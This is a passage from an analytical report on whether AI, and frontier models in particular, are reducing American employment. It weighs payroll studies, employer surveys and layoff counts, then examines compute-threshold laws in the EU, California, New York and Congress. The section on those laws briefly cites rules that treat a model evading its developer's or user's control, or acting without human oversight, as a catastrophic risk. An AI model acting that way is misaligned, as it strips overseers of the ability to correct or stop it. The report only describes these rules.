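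The American Community Survey, a larger government survey, provides a closer check on the payroll results. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, compared with 13 points less in the ADP sample. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the differences were 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The gap therefore seems real in private office work, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19% figure to all young Americans.

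Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) measures observed exposure, which takes account of the tasks people already use AI for as well as those a model could do in theory. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Anthropic sells the models whose use it measures, and a finding of job losses would be uncomfortable for the company, but its result is close to that of the payroll study.

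### Denmark, France and Canada

The best evidence against a large effect, at least up to 2024, comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no change in exposed workers' pay or hours, and they also compared workplaces that had adopted chatbots with workplaces that had not. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, employment of young workers in exposed occupations declined in Denmark much as it did in the United States, but the comparison showed that AI adoption was not the reason. Without that comparison, the Danish decline would probably have looked like further evidence that AI was hurting young workers.

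The comparison could still miss an effect if employers without chatbots also cut junior hiring because they expected to need fewer people soon. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from other firms in other ways. SIEPR cites American research in which employment at firms that bought AI services grew by 10% over two years. But growing firms may be more likely to buy these services, and, as with robots, some of the growth may come at the expense of competitors.

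French evidence from October 2026 is closer to the American pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France, found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. The study also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending, which leaves employers with fewer vacancies to fill, so the drop in hiring does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs.

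French firms use generative AI widely enough that it could affect employment. In a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used it, mainly in support functions. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

There is less evidence in Canada that AI is to blame. In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. It grew more slowly among people aged 15 to 29 than among people aged 30 to 49, but some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and they could not separate the effects of AI from those of demographic change or trade tensions with the United States. In *The Weakest Link*,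 Royer and Tapp (2026) found that the deterioration since early 2023 was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers compete for jobs as programmers or analysts, so AI probably doesn't explain most of the deterioration.

Even in Canada, though, the problem for exposed workers is getting hired. The Bank of Canada reports that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019 relative to other occupations, mainly because unemployed people from those occupations are taking longer to find work. Workers in exposed occupations have not been losing jobs at a higher rate than other workers.

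### Frontier models or any competent model?

If general models did cause part of the American gap, it would matter for regulation whether employers needed the best models available or could have cut hiring with older, cheaper ones. Dates provide some evidence on this question.

| Period | Jobs exposed to AI | General models in use |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Vacancies peak and start to fall | GPT-3, built into a few products |
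| November 2022 to June 2023 | Gap in young employment opens | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, then GPT-4 from March 2023 |
| 2024 | Decline becomes significant in the within-firm comparison | GPT-4, its competitors and cheaper small models |
| July 2025 | Gap reaches 15% | Reasoning models and coding agents |
| June 2026 | Gap reaches 19% | More capable agents that can do longer tasks |

The fall in vacancies in 2022 is weak evidence that general models reduced hiring, since hardly any employers were using one. The models of 2024 are a more plausible cause of later job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a set of software problems on which the best AI score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. But more firms were also using AI by then, so we can't tell from the timing whether employers were responding to better models or belatedly adopting earlier ones.

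The gap has not widened faster as models have improved. It grew by 15 points in the 32 months to July 2025, about half a point a month, and by 4 points in the next 11 months, just under 0.4 a month. If each new frontier model made many more junior jobs unnecessary, we might expect the gap to widen faster. But firms take time to change how they work, so the newest models may not have had their full effect yet.

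The exposure scores also suggest that employers can cut many of these jobs without a frontier model. The scores reflect judgments about what language models could do in the GPT-4 era, and they still identify the occupations where employment of young workers has fallen furthest behind. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but an employer who could do without a junior analyst by using it could use a small, cheap model today. However, the best models may still have a real advantage at doing a junior's whole job unsupervised, as opposed to speeding up half of the tasks.

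Some of the gap may not come from general models. Bank tellers have relatively high exposure scores, but phone banking and branch closures were reducing their numbers years before ChatGPT. A high score means that a language model could speed up the work, and narrow software can often do the same work. Ordinary accounting programs could therefore be responsible for part of a fall in junior hiring in exposed office jobs.

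The payroll data can't settle the question because ADP removes firms' names, so researchers can't find out which models each firm uses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states by their use of Claude. In the states with the highest use, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states with the lowest use. This is consistent with general models reducing employment, but high-use states may differ in other ways, and the measure doesn't distinguish Anthropic's largest models from its smallest. A better test would track junior hiring over time at similar firms, some using the newest models and others using older or cheaper ones.

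Frontier models could also reduce hiring before they do any of the work. A manager who expects next year's model to handle junior tasks may not hire graduates this year, even if the current model isn't good enough. Those graduates would miss out on jobs because of a forecast about frontier AI, and records of which models the firm used wouldn't show this.

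## Counting the losses: what can be attributed to which technology

No official American statistic records which technology eliminated a job. Researchers instead use scores of how easily machines could do the work of each occupation, surveys of employers, and the reasons companies give when they announce layoffs. Most of these sources don't distinguish robots or forecasting programs from large language models, so they are better evidence of how much automation there is than of which kind.

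### Two scores for the same occupations

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares jobs using an older risk score and a newer one. The older score comes from Frey and Osborne, who in 2017 estimated the probability that computers or robots could take over each of 702 occupations. They put about 47% of American jobs at high risk and expected people to keep an advantage in creative work, dealing with other people, and handling objects in cluttered places.

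Tomlinson and colleagues created the newer score, AI applicability, from 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024. An occupation scores highly if people use Copilot for many of its activities, and Copilot completes them successfully and can handle a large part of each. Copilot runs on general models, and the older score predates ChatGPT by five years, so the newer score might seem to measure exposure to general technology and the older one exposure to narrow technology.

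Broady and colleagues started with the 40 occupations that scored highest on AI applicability and the 40 that scored lowest. They could match 70 of these to the older scores. They looked up how employment in each changed between 2019 and 2024.

| Group of occupations | Change in employment, 2019–2024 | How the paper combines occupations |
|---|---|---|
| High automation risk (36) | −3% | Simple average |
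| Moderate automation risk (18) | −6% | Simple average |
| Low automation risk (16) | +8% | Simple average |
| Highest AI applicability | +4% | Total jobs |
| Lowest AI applicability | −1% | Total jobs |

The first three rows and the last two are calculated differently, so they can't by themselves show that narrow automation eliminated jobs and general models did not. A simple average counts an occupation with a few hundred workers as much as customer service, which employs millions. If we also take a simple average of the occupations with the highest AI applicability, their 4% growth becomes a fall of about 0.4%.

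The averages are also sensitive to single occupations. Employment of models (people who pose for photographs) rose by 131%, and without them the average decline in the high-risk group doubles to about 6%. This is the same as in the moderate-risk group, but we would expect a larger decline if the score closely tracked the effects of narrow automation.

The overlap between the scores is a bigger problem. Of the 36 occupations at high risk of automation, 15 are also among those with the highest AI applicability. Telemarketers, whose numbers fell by 51%, score highly on both. Automatic diallers, chatbots and people who no longer answer calls from strangers could all have contributed to the fall, and neither score can be used to separate their effects. The sample also leaves out bank tellers and cashiers, because it includes only occupations at the two extremes of AI applicability.

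The pandemic also makes job losses harder to attribute to technology. The occupations least suited to AI lost 9.5% of their jobs in 2020 and had not quite recovered by 2024, for reasons that had little to do with automation or AI. Only the last two years of the period came after ChatGPT's release. Employment in the occupations most suited to AI peaked at 8.66 million in 2023 and fell to 8.62 million in 2024, while employment in the least suited grew by 2.4%. This is consistent with general models beginning to affect employment around 2024, but it is one small change in one year.

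Broady and colleagues say their findings do not prove that automation or AI caused the changes. The paper does show that exposure scores predict job loss poorly, since the largest fall and the largest rise both occurred in the high-risk group. Newer scores are also inconsistent with one another, according to a Brookings review of research on AI and work. For example, several clerical occupations rank high on scores of what AI could do but low on scores of what people currently use it for.

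### What employers report

In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, the Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 firms separately about AI, robots, other dedicated equipment, specialised software and cloud computing. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses the answers to show that few firms used AI or robots, but that large firms used all five technologies more than small ones did. As a result, the share of workers whose employer used a given technology was higher than the share of firms that used it, and ranged from about 12% to 64%.

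Firms that had adopted these technologies reported needing more skilled workers, but they reported limited or ambiguous effects on the size of their workforce. They also paid a smaller share of their income to workers than other firms did. We would expect this if machines had taken over some tasks, and asking about headcount would not reveal it.

This survey comes closer than any other source to the comparison we need, but its answers cover 2016 to 2018, when almost all the AI that businesses used was narrow, such as software for spotting fraud or faulty parts. It therefore provides useful evidence about narrow systems but almost none about general models. Like other firm-level studies, it also misses jobs lost at competitors of the firms that adopted AI.

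Newer Census figures come from a different survey, which asks about AI as a whole, so a shop that forecasts sales with machine learning and a law firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot can both answer yes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0% of American business establishments now use AI and that another 28.2% expect to within six months. The share is over 60% among computing and publishing firms. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so earlier figures are not comparable.

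Few of these firms report any effect on jobs. SIEPR cites Census data in which 5% of firms said AI had changed their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their investments in AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

However, total employment can fall even when as many firms report gains as losses. If ten small firms each hire one person because of AI and ten large firms each cut 50, the survey shows a tie despite a net loss of 490 jobs. Executives may also not count a vacancy they never advertised as a change in employment. These surveys make a very large effect unlikely up to mid-2026, but they can't rule out a moderate one or separate the effects of different technologies.

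### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the cuts that American employers announce. It has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023.

| Year | Announced job cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,247 |
| 2024 | 12,742 |
| 2025 | 54,836 |
| 2026, to November | 142,393 |
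| Total | 214,218 |

*AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (IANS, 2026) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives the latest. The 2023 figure is Challenger's running total minus the figures for later years.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) also has categories for other technology, and this division superficially resembles the split between narrow and general systems. The report lists 112,713 job cuts attributed to "Artificial Intelligence" in the first seven months of the year, 1,353 to "Technological Update (automation)", and 12 to "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Taken literally, these figures mean that AI eliminated about 83 jobs for every one that other automation eliminated.

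Challenger's categories record what companies say, and many employers now use "AI" for almost any software, so the categories don't reliably show which technology caused a layoff. Challenger uses the label "possibly AI" when a company gives new technology as the main reason for a layoff and only alludes to AI. It put 20,219 cuts in that category in 2025, but only 12 in the first seven months of 2026.

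Some of the apparent surge may therefore reflect a change in how companies word their explanations for job cuts. Cuts attributed outright to AI averaged about 4,600 a month in 2025 and 16,100 a month from January to July 2026, a 3.5-fold rise. Adding the "possibly AI" cuts to both periods lowers the increase to about 2.6-fold. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says that companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively.

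The 12 cuts show how hard the classification can be. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 posts for nurses who reviewed whether treatment was necessary, after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said AI was replacing them, which hospital leaders called misleading. Datavant sells some products that use AI, but the hospital did not make clear which product it bought, so Challenger chose the "possibly AI" label. Even confirmation that the software used AI would not have shown whether it ran on a general model.

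Visa's announcement was easier to classify but not much more informative. The company said it would cut 7% of its staff in an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger attributed the cuts to AI. The statement doesn't show whether an AI system was already doing those employees' work or Visa expected one to do it later.

In November, employers in older industries also began attributing job cuts to AI. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Andy Challenger told Giella that consumer products makers and insurers were now tying "AI and automation" to their long-term plans. Product supply means factories and warehouses, where much of the automation is likely to be robots and other narrow machinery. If cuts like these are recorded under AI, the AI total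 also includes jobs lost to robots.

Monthly totals of job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to reflect changes in what the technology can do. Companies attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. They attributed 20,992 in November, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs jump 16-fold in November as restructuring reaches non-technology firms"). A few large employers can account for most of a month's total, which also includes cuts that a company plans to spread over several years.

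### How big is 5,000 a month?

In Goldman Sachs's own count, economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs found 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. Challenger's total up to October 2026 was about 193,000. The two counts are fairly close, but both rely on companies' public explanations, so their agreement does not show that those explanations are true.

Goldman's period covers 42 months:

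208,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 4,950 layoffs a month

American employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October 2026, according to *Job Market* (Carter, 2026). That official figure includes people fired for poor performance or whose seasonal jobs ended. If October was a typical month, layoffs attributed to AI made up about 0.3% of the total. But the pace has risen. Challenger's AI count averaged about 12,900 a month in the first 11 months of 2026, or 0.8% of that total.

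Yet Giella reports that AI accounted for 21% of job cuts in 2026. Both percentages are correct, because the 21% is a share of announced cuts only. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November, about 63,000 a month, which is 4% of all layoffs. Nobody knows how often AI played a part in the other 96%. The 0.3% figure is calculated as if it never did. Applying the 21% to all layoffs would mean that AI causes more than 300,000 layoffs a month, which is implausible because large technology companies are heavily overrepresented among the announcements.

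Attrition could account for more job losses than either figure. About 5.2 million people left their jobs in October for any reason, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026), so some 3.6 million left without being laid off. If, for illustration, AI led employers not to replace one in every 100 of them, 36,000 jobs a month would disappear without any company announcing it, seven times Goldman's count of AI-attributed layoffs.

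Goldman has tried to estimate this wider effect. Lichtenberg reports that, as of June 2026, Goldman's model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Goldman also finds that industries with more AI adoption have had weaker growth in non-manufacturing jobs and higher unemployment. This is a correlation, and the same industries hired heavily during the pandemic. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August Goldman still described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers.

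*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services, both highly exposed to AI, led a rise in job openings in October 2026. Openings are not hires, but if employers were generally cutting back on exposed office work, that should have reduced openings.

### Reasons to blame AI, and reasons not to

Executives have a motive to blame AI for ordinary layoffs. Brookings points out that a chief executive can more proudly attribute a layoff to AI than to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Investors also keep asking companies how AI will make them more efficient, and companies can point to layoffs as an answer. SIEPR notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs.

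Some companies cut staff to pay for AI rather than to replace workers with it. Broady and colleagues describe layoffs at Oracle that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees while the company spends more on AI data centres. These cuts may have a stronger link to frontier AI than most, because training and running the largest models makes the data centres so expensive. But they can happen even if no model can do the work of the people who leave. If the investment boom ended, such cuts could stop even if the models remained as capable as before.

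Companies also have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI. Doing so may please investors but puts off current and future employees, and Andy Challenger expects firms to choose their words more carefully as regulation takes shape. The timing of layoffs can hide automation too. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. An employer that dismisses people in a recession can truthfully cite economic conditions, even if software lets it manage without them afterwards.

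New York asks about automation on the notices that larger companies must file with the state before a mass layoff. A company has less reason to boast to a labour department than to its shareholders, so it may exaggerate automation's role less on the notice than in a press release. It may also understate that role, because answering yes invites attention from unions and reporters. A firm that laid people off to pay for data centres could truthfully answer no. The notices also leave out small layoffs and unfilled vacancies, so even a year without a yes would be weak evidence that automation had eliminated few jobs. The answers would be most useful when compared with what the same companies told investors about the same cuts.

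Productivity data can be used to check for job losses without relying on what companies say. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) argues that if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and that generally it was not. This is good evidence against mass replacement by highly productive machines, at least up to January 2026, but much weaker evidence against so-so automation, which replaces workers while raising productivity only slightly.

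### A rough split

General models were hardly used before late 2022, so narrow systems, including robots, account for practically all the jobs lost to technology up to then. Attributing losses is harder for the four years since.

The estimates below are all given as losses per year, but they can't be added together because some measure net job loss, some count layoffs, and the last measures displacement before counting any new work that makes up for it.

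| What the estimate measures | Jobs a year |
|---|---|
| Net national loss from robots, 1993–2007 | about 29,000 |
| Fall in bank tellers from all causes, 2020–2023 | about 28,000 |
| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 (Goldman) | about 59,000 |
| Net drag from AI, mid-2026 (Goldman) | about 132,000 |
| Displacement by all automation, if the 1987–2017 rate still held | about 1.1 million |

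The figure in the last row is 0.70% of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls today, where 0.70% is Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of how much displacement reduced the demand for labour each year. This assumes the whole effect is lost jobs, although some of it would be lower pay.

If Goldman's model is right, AI is now reducing employment more than four times as fast as robots did between 1993 and 2007. But robots are only one narrow technology. The two Goldman figures are between 5% and 12% of the figure in the last row, which is the displacement automation would be causing at its earlier pace. On these numbers, narrow systems would still account for most displacement today.

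That range is rough and could be wrong in either direction. General models would account for a larger share if they have stopped employers from hiring many young people not counted in either Goldman figure, or if narrow automation has slowed since 2017. Their share would be smaller if companies are using AI as an excuse for job cuts, or if much of what they call AI is ordinary software. The net loss from general models since May 2023 could be close to zero, as the Census answers suggest. It would be about 460,000 if Goldman's figure of 11,000 a month applied to all 42 months, but that probably overstates what Goldman's model implies, because far fewer firms used AI in 2023.

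AI has also created some jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, up from 212,000 in the version Fortune reported in June. These jobs last only until the buildings are finished, and few will go to laid-off copywriters. But they mean AI's total effect on American employment could currently be positive, even if the models themselves are displacing people.

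None of the counts separates losses caused by frontier models from losses caused by cheaper general models, so frontier models could account for anything from almost none to nearly all of the losses from general models. The studies of customer service and young workers give reasons to doubt that the share is close to all.

### Data that would settle it

Better layoff notices would make attribution a little easier. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) reports that California passed a law in September 2026 requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. A New York bill would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce. But "AI or other automated technology" covers packing robots as well as chatbots. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm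 Lightcast want companies that cite AI to name the work it changes. Notices should also name the product and any AI model inside it.

The Census Bureau could repeat the technology questions from its 2019 survey every year, with separate lines for general models, narrow AI, robots and ordinary software. Linking the answers to payroll records would show hiring, departures and pay at each firm before and after it adopted a new technology. Researchers would also need to compare whole local labour markets, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did for robots. Broady and colleagues also recommend difference-in-differences studies of particular firms, places and industries.

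To compare firms that use frontier models with similar firms that use older or cheaper ones, researchers would need records of which model each firm used and when. AI companies already hold much of this information in their billing systems.

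## Laws triggered by training compute: what they cover and what they leave out

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have used training compute thresholds to identify the AI models they consider most dangerous, and a bill in the US Congress would do the same nationally. Most of the technology that has displaced workers so far falls far below these thresholds or involves no training at all. When a system that displaces workers exceeds them, its developer's duties mainly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not jobs.

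### Four laws and their triggers

| Law | Compute threshold | Harm it targets | Does job loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Not named, but arguable |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No |
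| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as in California | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (pending) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as in California | No |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and may consider how many businesses use it.

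In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for other systemic risks.

Under California's SB 53, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

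Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as H.R. 9925 in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The printed bill sets its threshold at "10✖26" operations, which is literally 260, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives the intended figure of 10²⁶.

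All the bill's duties for developers begin at that threshold and increase with the developer's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Developer | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI | Also publish and follow a risk framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, register, and report on risks from internal use |
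| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI | Also hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

Spending on AI does not by itself trigger any duties under the bill. A bank could spend $2 billion on AI that replaces its staff and have no duties, as long as it did not train a frontier model itself.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time under a final order. States could no longer impose new frontier transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers. According to Trahan's office, the bill preserves rules on use and deployment, so states could still regulate how employers use AI.

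### Would mass layoffs count as a catastrophe?

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

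Suppose a frontier model leads employers to lay off 50,000 call-centre workers who each earn $40,000. The workers lose $2 billion a year in pay, twice the bill's threshold for property damage. But the bill probably wouldn't cover these layoffs, or even five million of them, because future pay is unlikely to count as property, the layoffs take place at many companies over many months, and lawful dismissal isn't on the bill's list of acts.

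The bill's test of whether a developer has done enough about safety also leaves out job loss. A licensed verifier would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't define benefits, so a developer could presumably count employers' savings on labour, while the jobs lost as a result would not count against the model.

The EU AI Act could cover job loss more readily. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which excludes displacement by narrow software. But someone could argue that a sudden wave of unemployment caused by frontier models counts as a serious effect on "society as a whole", and the Act's introductory recitals mention economic security. The code of practice does not name job loss among its four main risks, so developers do not currently have a duty to address it.

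Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, covered catastrophic risk, the workforce, education and research, and labour groups were among its opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act supplies the legislative text for only one part of that draft, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. Legislators can therefore combine rules on catastrophic risk with measures for workers and later separate them.

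### How far below the thresholds most systems fall

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip used in data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 1,000 of these chips running for a year, and reaching 10²⁶ would take about 10,000.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁵ (EU) | Compared with 10²⁶ (US laws) |
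|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot following a programmed path | None | 0 | 0 |
| Banking app with its own cheque reader | At most 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 1/53,000 | 1/530,000 |
| Google's neural translation engine, 2016 | About 7 × 10²¹ | 1/1,400 | 1/14,000 |
| Small open model, 8 billion parameters | About 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/6 | 1/60 |
| First ChatGPT model (GPT-3.5), 2022 | About 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 1/4 | 1/40 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times | 0.38 times |
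| Grok 4, 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times | 5 times |

The figures for Google's engine, GPT-3.5 and xAI's Grok 4 are estimates from Epoch AI's public database. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the database's figure for GPT-4o. The banking app figure is a generous upper limit that assumes the bank trained its cheque reader on one A100 for a week. The figure for the small open model is calculated from six operations per parameter per token and 36 trillion tokens of training text. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from 2025, is about the size of this model.

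Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train their newest frontier models, so this section uses Grok 4 as a proxy. The largest models of late 2026 probably took more compute to train than Grok 4 did.

These laws would not cover robots, banking apps or the 2016 translation engine even if the estimates were badly wrong. Google at first trained a separate model for each pair of languages, but a hundred such models together would have used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourteenth of the EU threshold.

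The first ChatGPT model also falls below both thresholds. OpenAI has never published its training compute, but the actual figure would have to be almost four times the estimate to reach the EU's threshold, the lower of the two. The model began to take work from freelance translators and writers, yet its compute alone would not have triggered the frontier duties in any of the four laws if they had been in force in November 2022. The Commission could still have designated it, but probably only after seeing how many people used it.

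Developers of small open models still have some duties in Europe. The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and developers of such models have lighter duties, mostly on documentation and copyright. Open models are exempt from some of these.

The EU Act also has rules for AI that employers use to hire, manage or dismiss people, regardless of the compute used to train it. These rules cover how employers make such decisions, but don't stop them from replacing workers with software.

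### Why the same work needs less compute each year

A job that requires a frontier model today may soon require only a model below the threshold, partly because algorithms are improving. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The compute needed would fall below the American threshold almost at once and below the European one after about 15 months.

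The rate is uncertain. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, gives a much higher estimate, which would cut the 15 months to about seven. But its author accepted a reader's point that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it was.

Distillation lets a small model (the student) gain abilities from a large one (the teacher). The student's developer benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, but regulators typically count only the student's own training, according to an article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

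*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) describes a more recent case. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a reasoning model by training Meta's open 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about a million worked examples from a stronger model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that this final training step cost under $1,000, while all the research behind Llama and the stronger model cost closer to $1 billion. If each example contained 5,000 tokens, the final step took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, around a five-thousandth of the EU threshold.

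A law can count compute used before the final training step. The FRONTIER Act adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, and the EU Act's recitals also include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But training Llama took less than 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-operations rule, so the total would probably still fall below both thresholds.

Reasoning training, in which a model practises solving problems step by step, makes total compute a poorer guide to ability. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of PhD-level science and 50% on hard maths problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4o. Adding 10% to GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 4.2 × 10²⁵, still well below the American threshold.

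Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that laws should exclude fine-tuning when counting training compute, since it usually took around 1% as much compute as the main training run. That advice now looks dated, because Epoch AI found a year later that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Tools such as web search and code execution can also improve a system without further training.

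Falling prices give more employers a reason to use frontier models, but they don't move any model below a threshold, because the laws count operations used in training. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches that score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

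If a customer-service query costs 10 cents with a frontier model today, a 13-fold fall in price over a year would bring it below 1 cent. The five tests behind the estimate cover maths, science and games of skill, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), and none of them tests a model on an actual job. An employer also pays for people to check the work and fix mistakes, and those costs may fall much more slowly.

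### More models above the threshold, and more ability below it

The number of models above the thresholds is growing because developers keep training larger models, even though each level of ability can be reached with less compute over time. Kumar and Manning report that about 30 publicly available models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025 and only two had exceeded 10²⁶. They expect 103 to 306 models above the lower figure and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028.

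To make this forecast, they projected how much compute the world will devote to AI, assumed that 30 to 40% of it goes into training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate of about fourfold a year. The database they used also leaves out many less prominent models, so their central estimates are more likely to be too low. But not every model they count will fall under EU or American law, since some developers release their models only in other countries.

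A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would be covered by a law that applied only to models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far.

The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and spending to limit its heavier duties to a few companies. Republican congressman Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, not on startups. But a startup that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

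### Do the laws miss most of the disruption?

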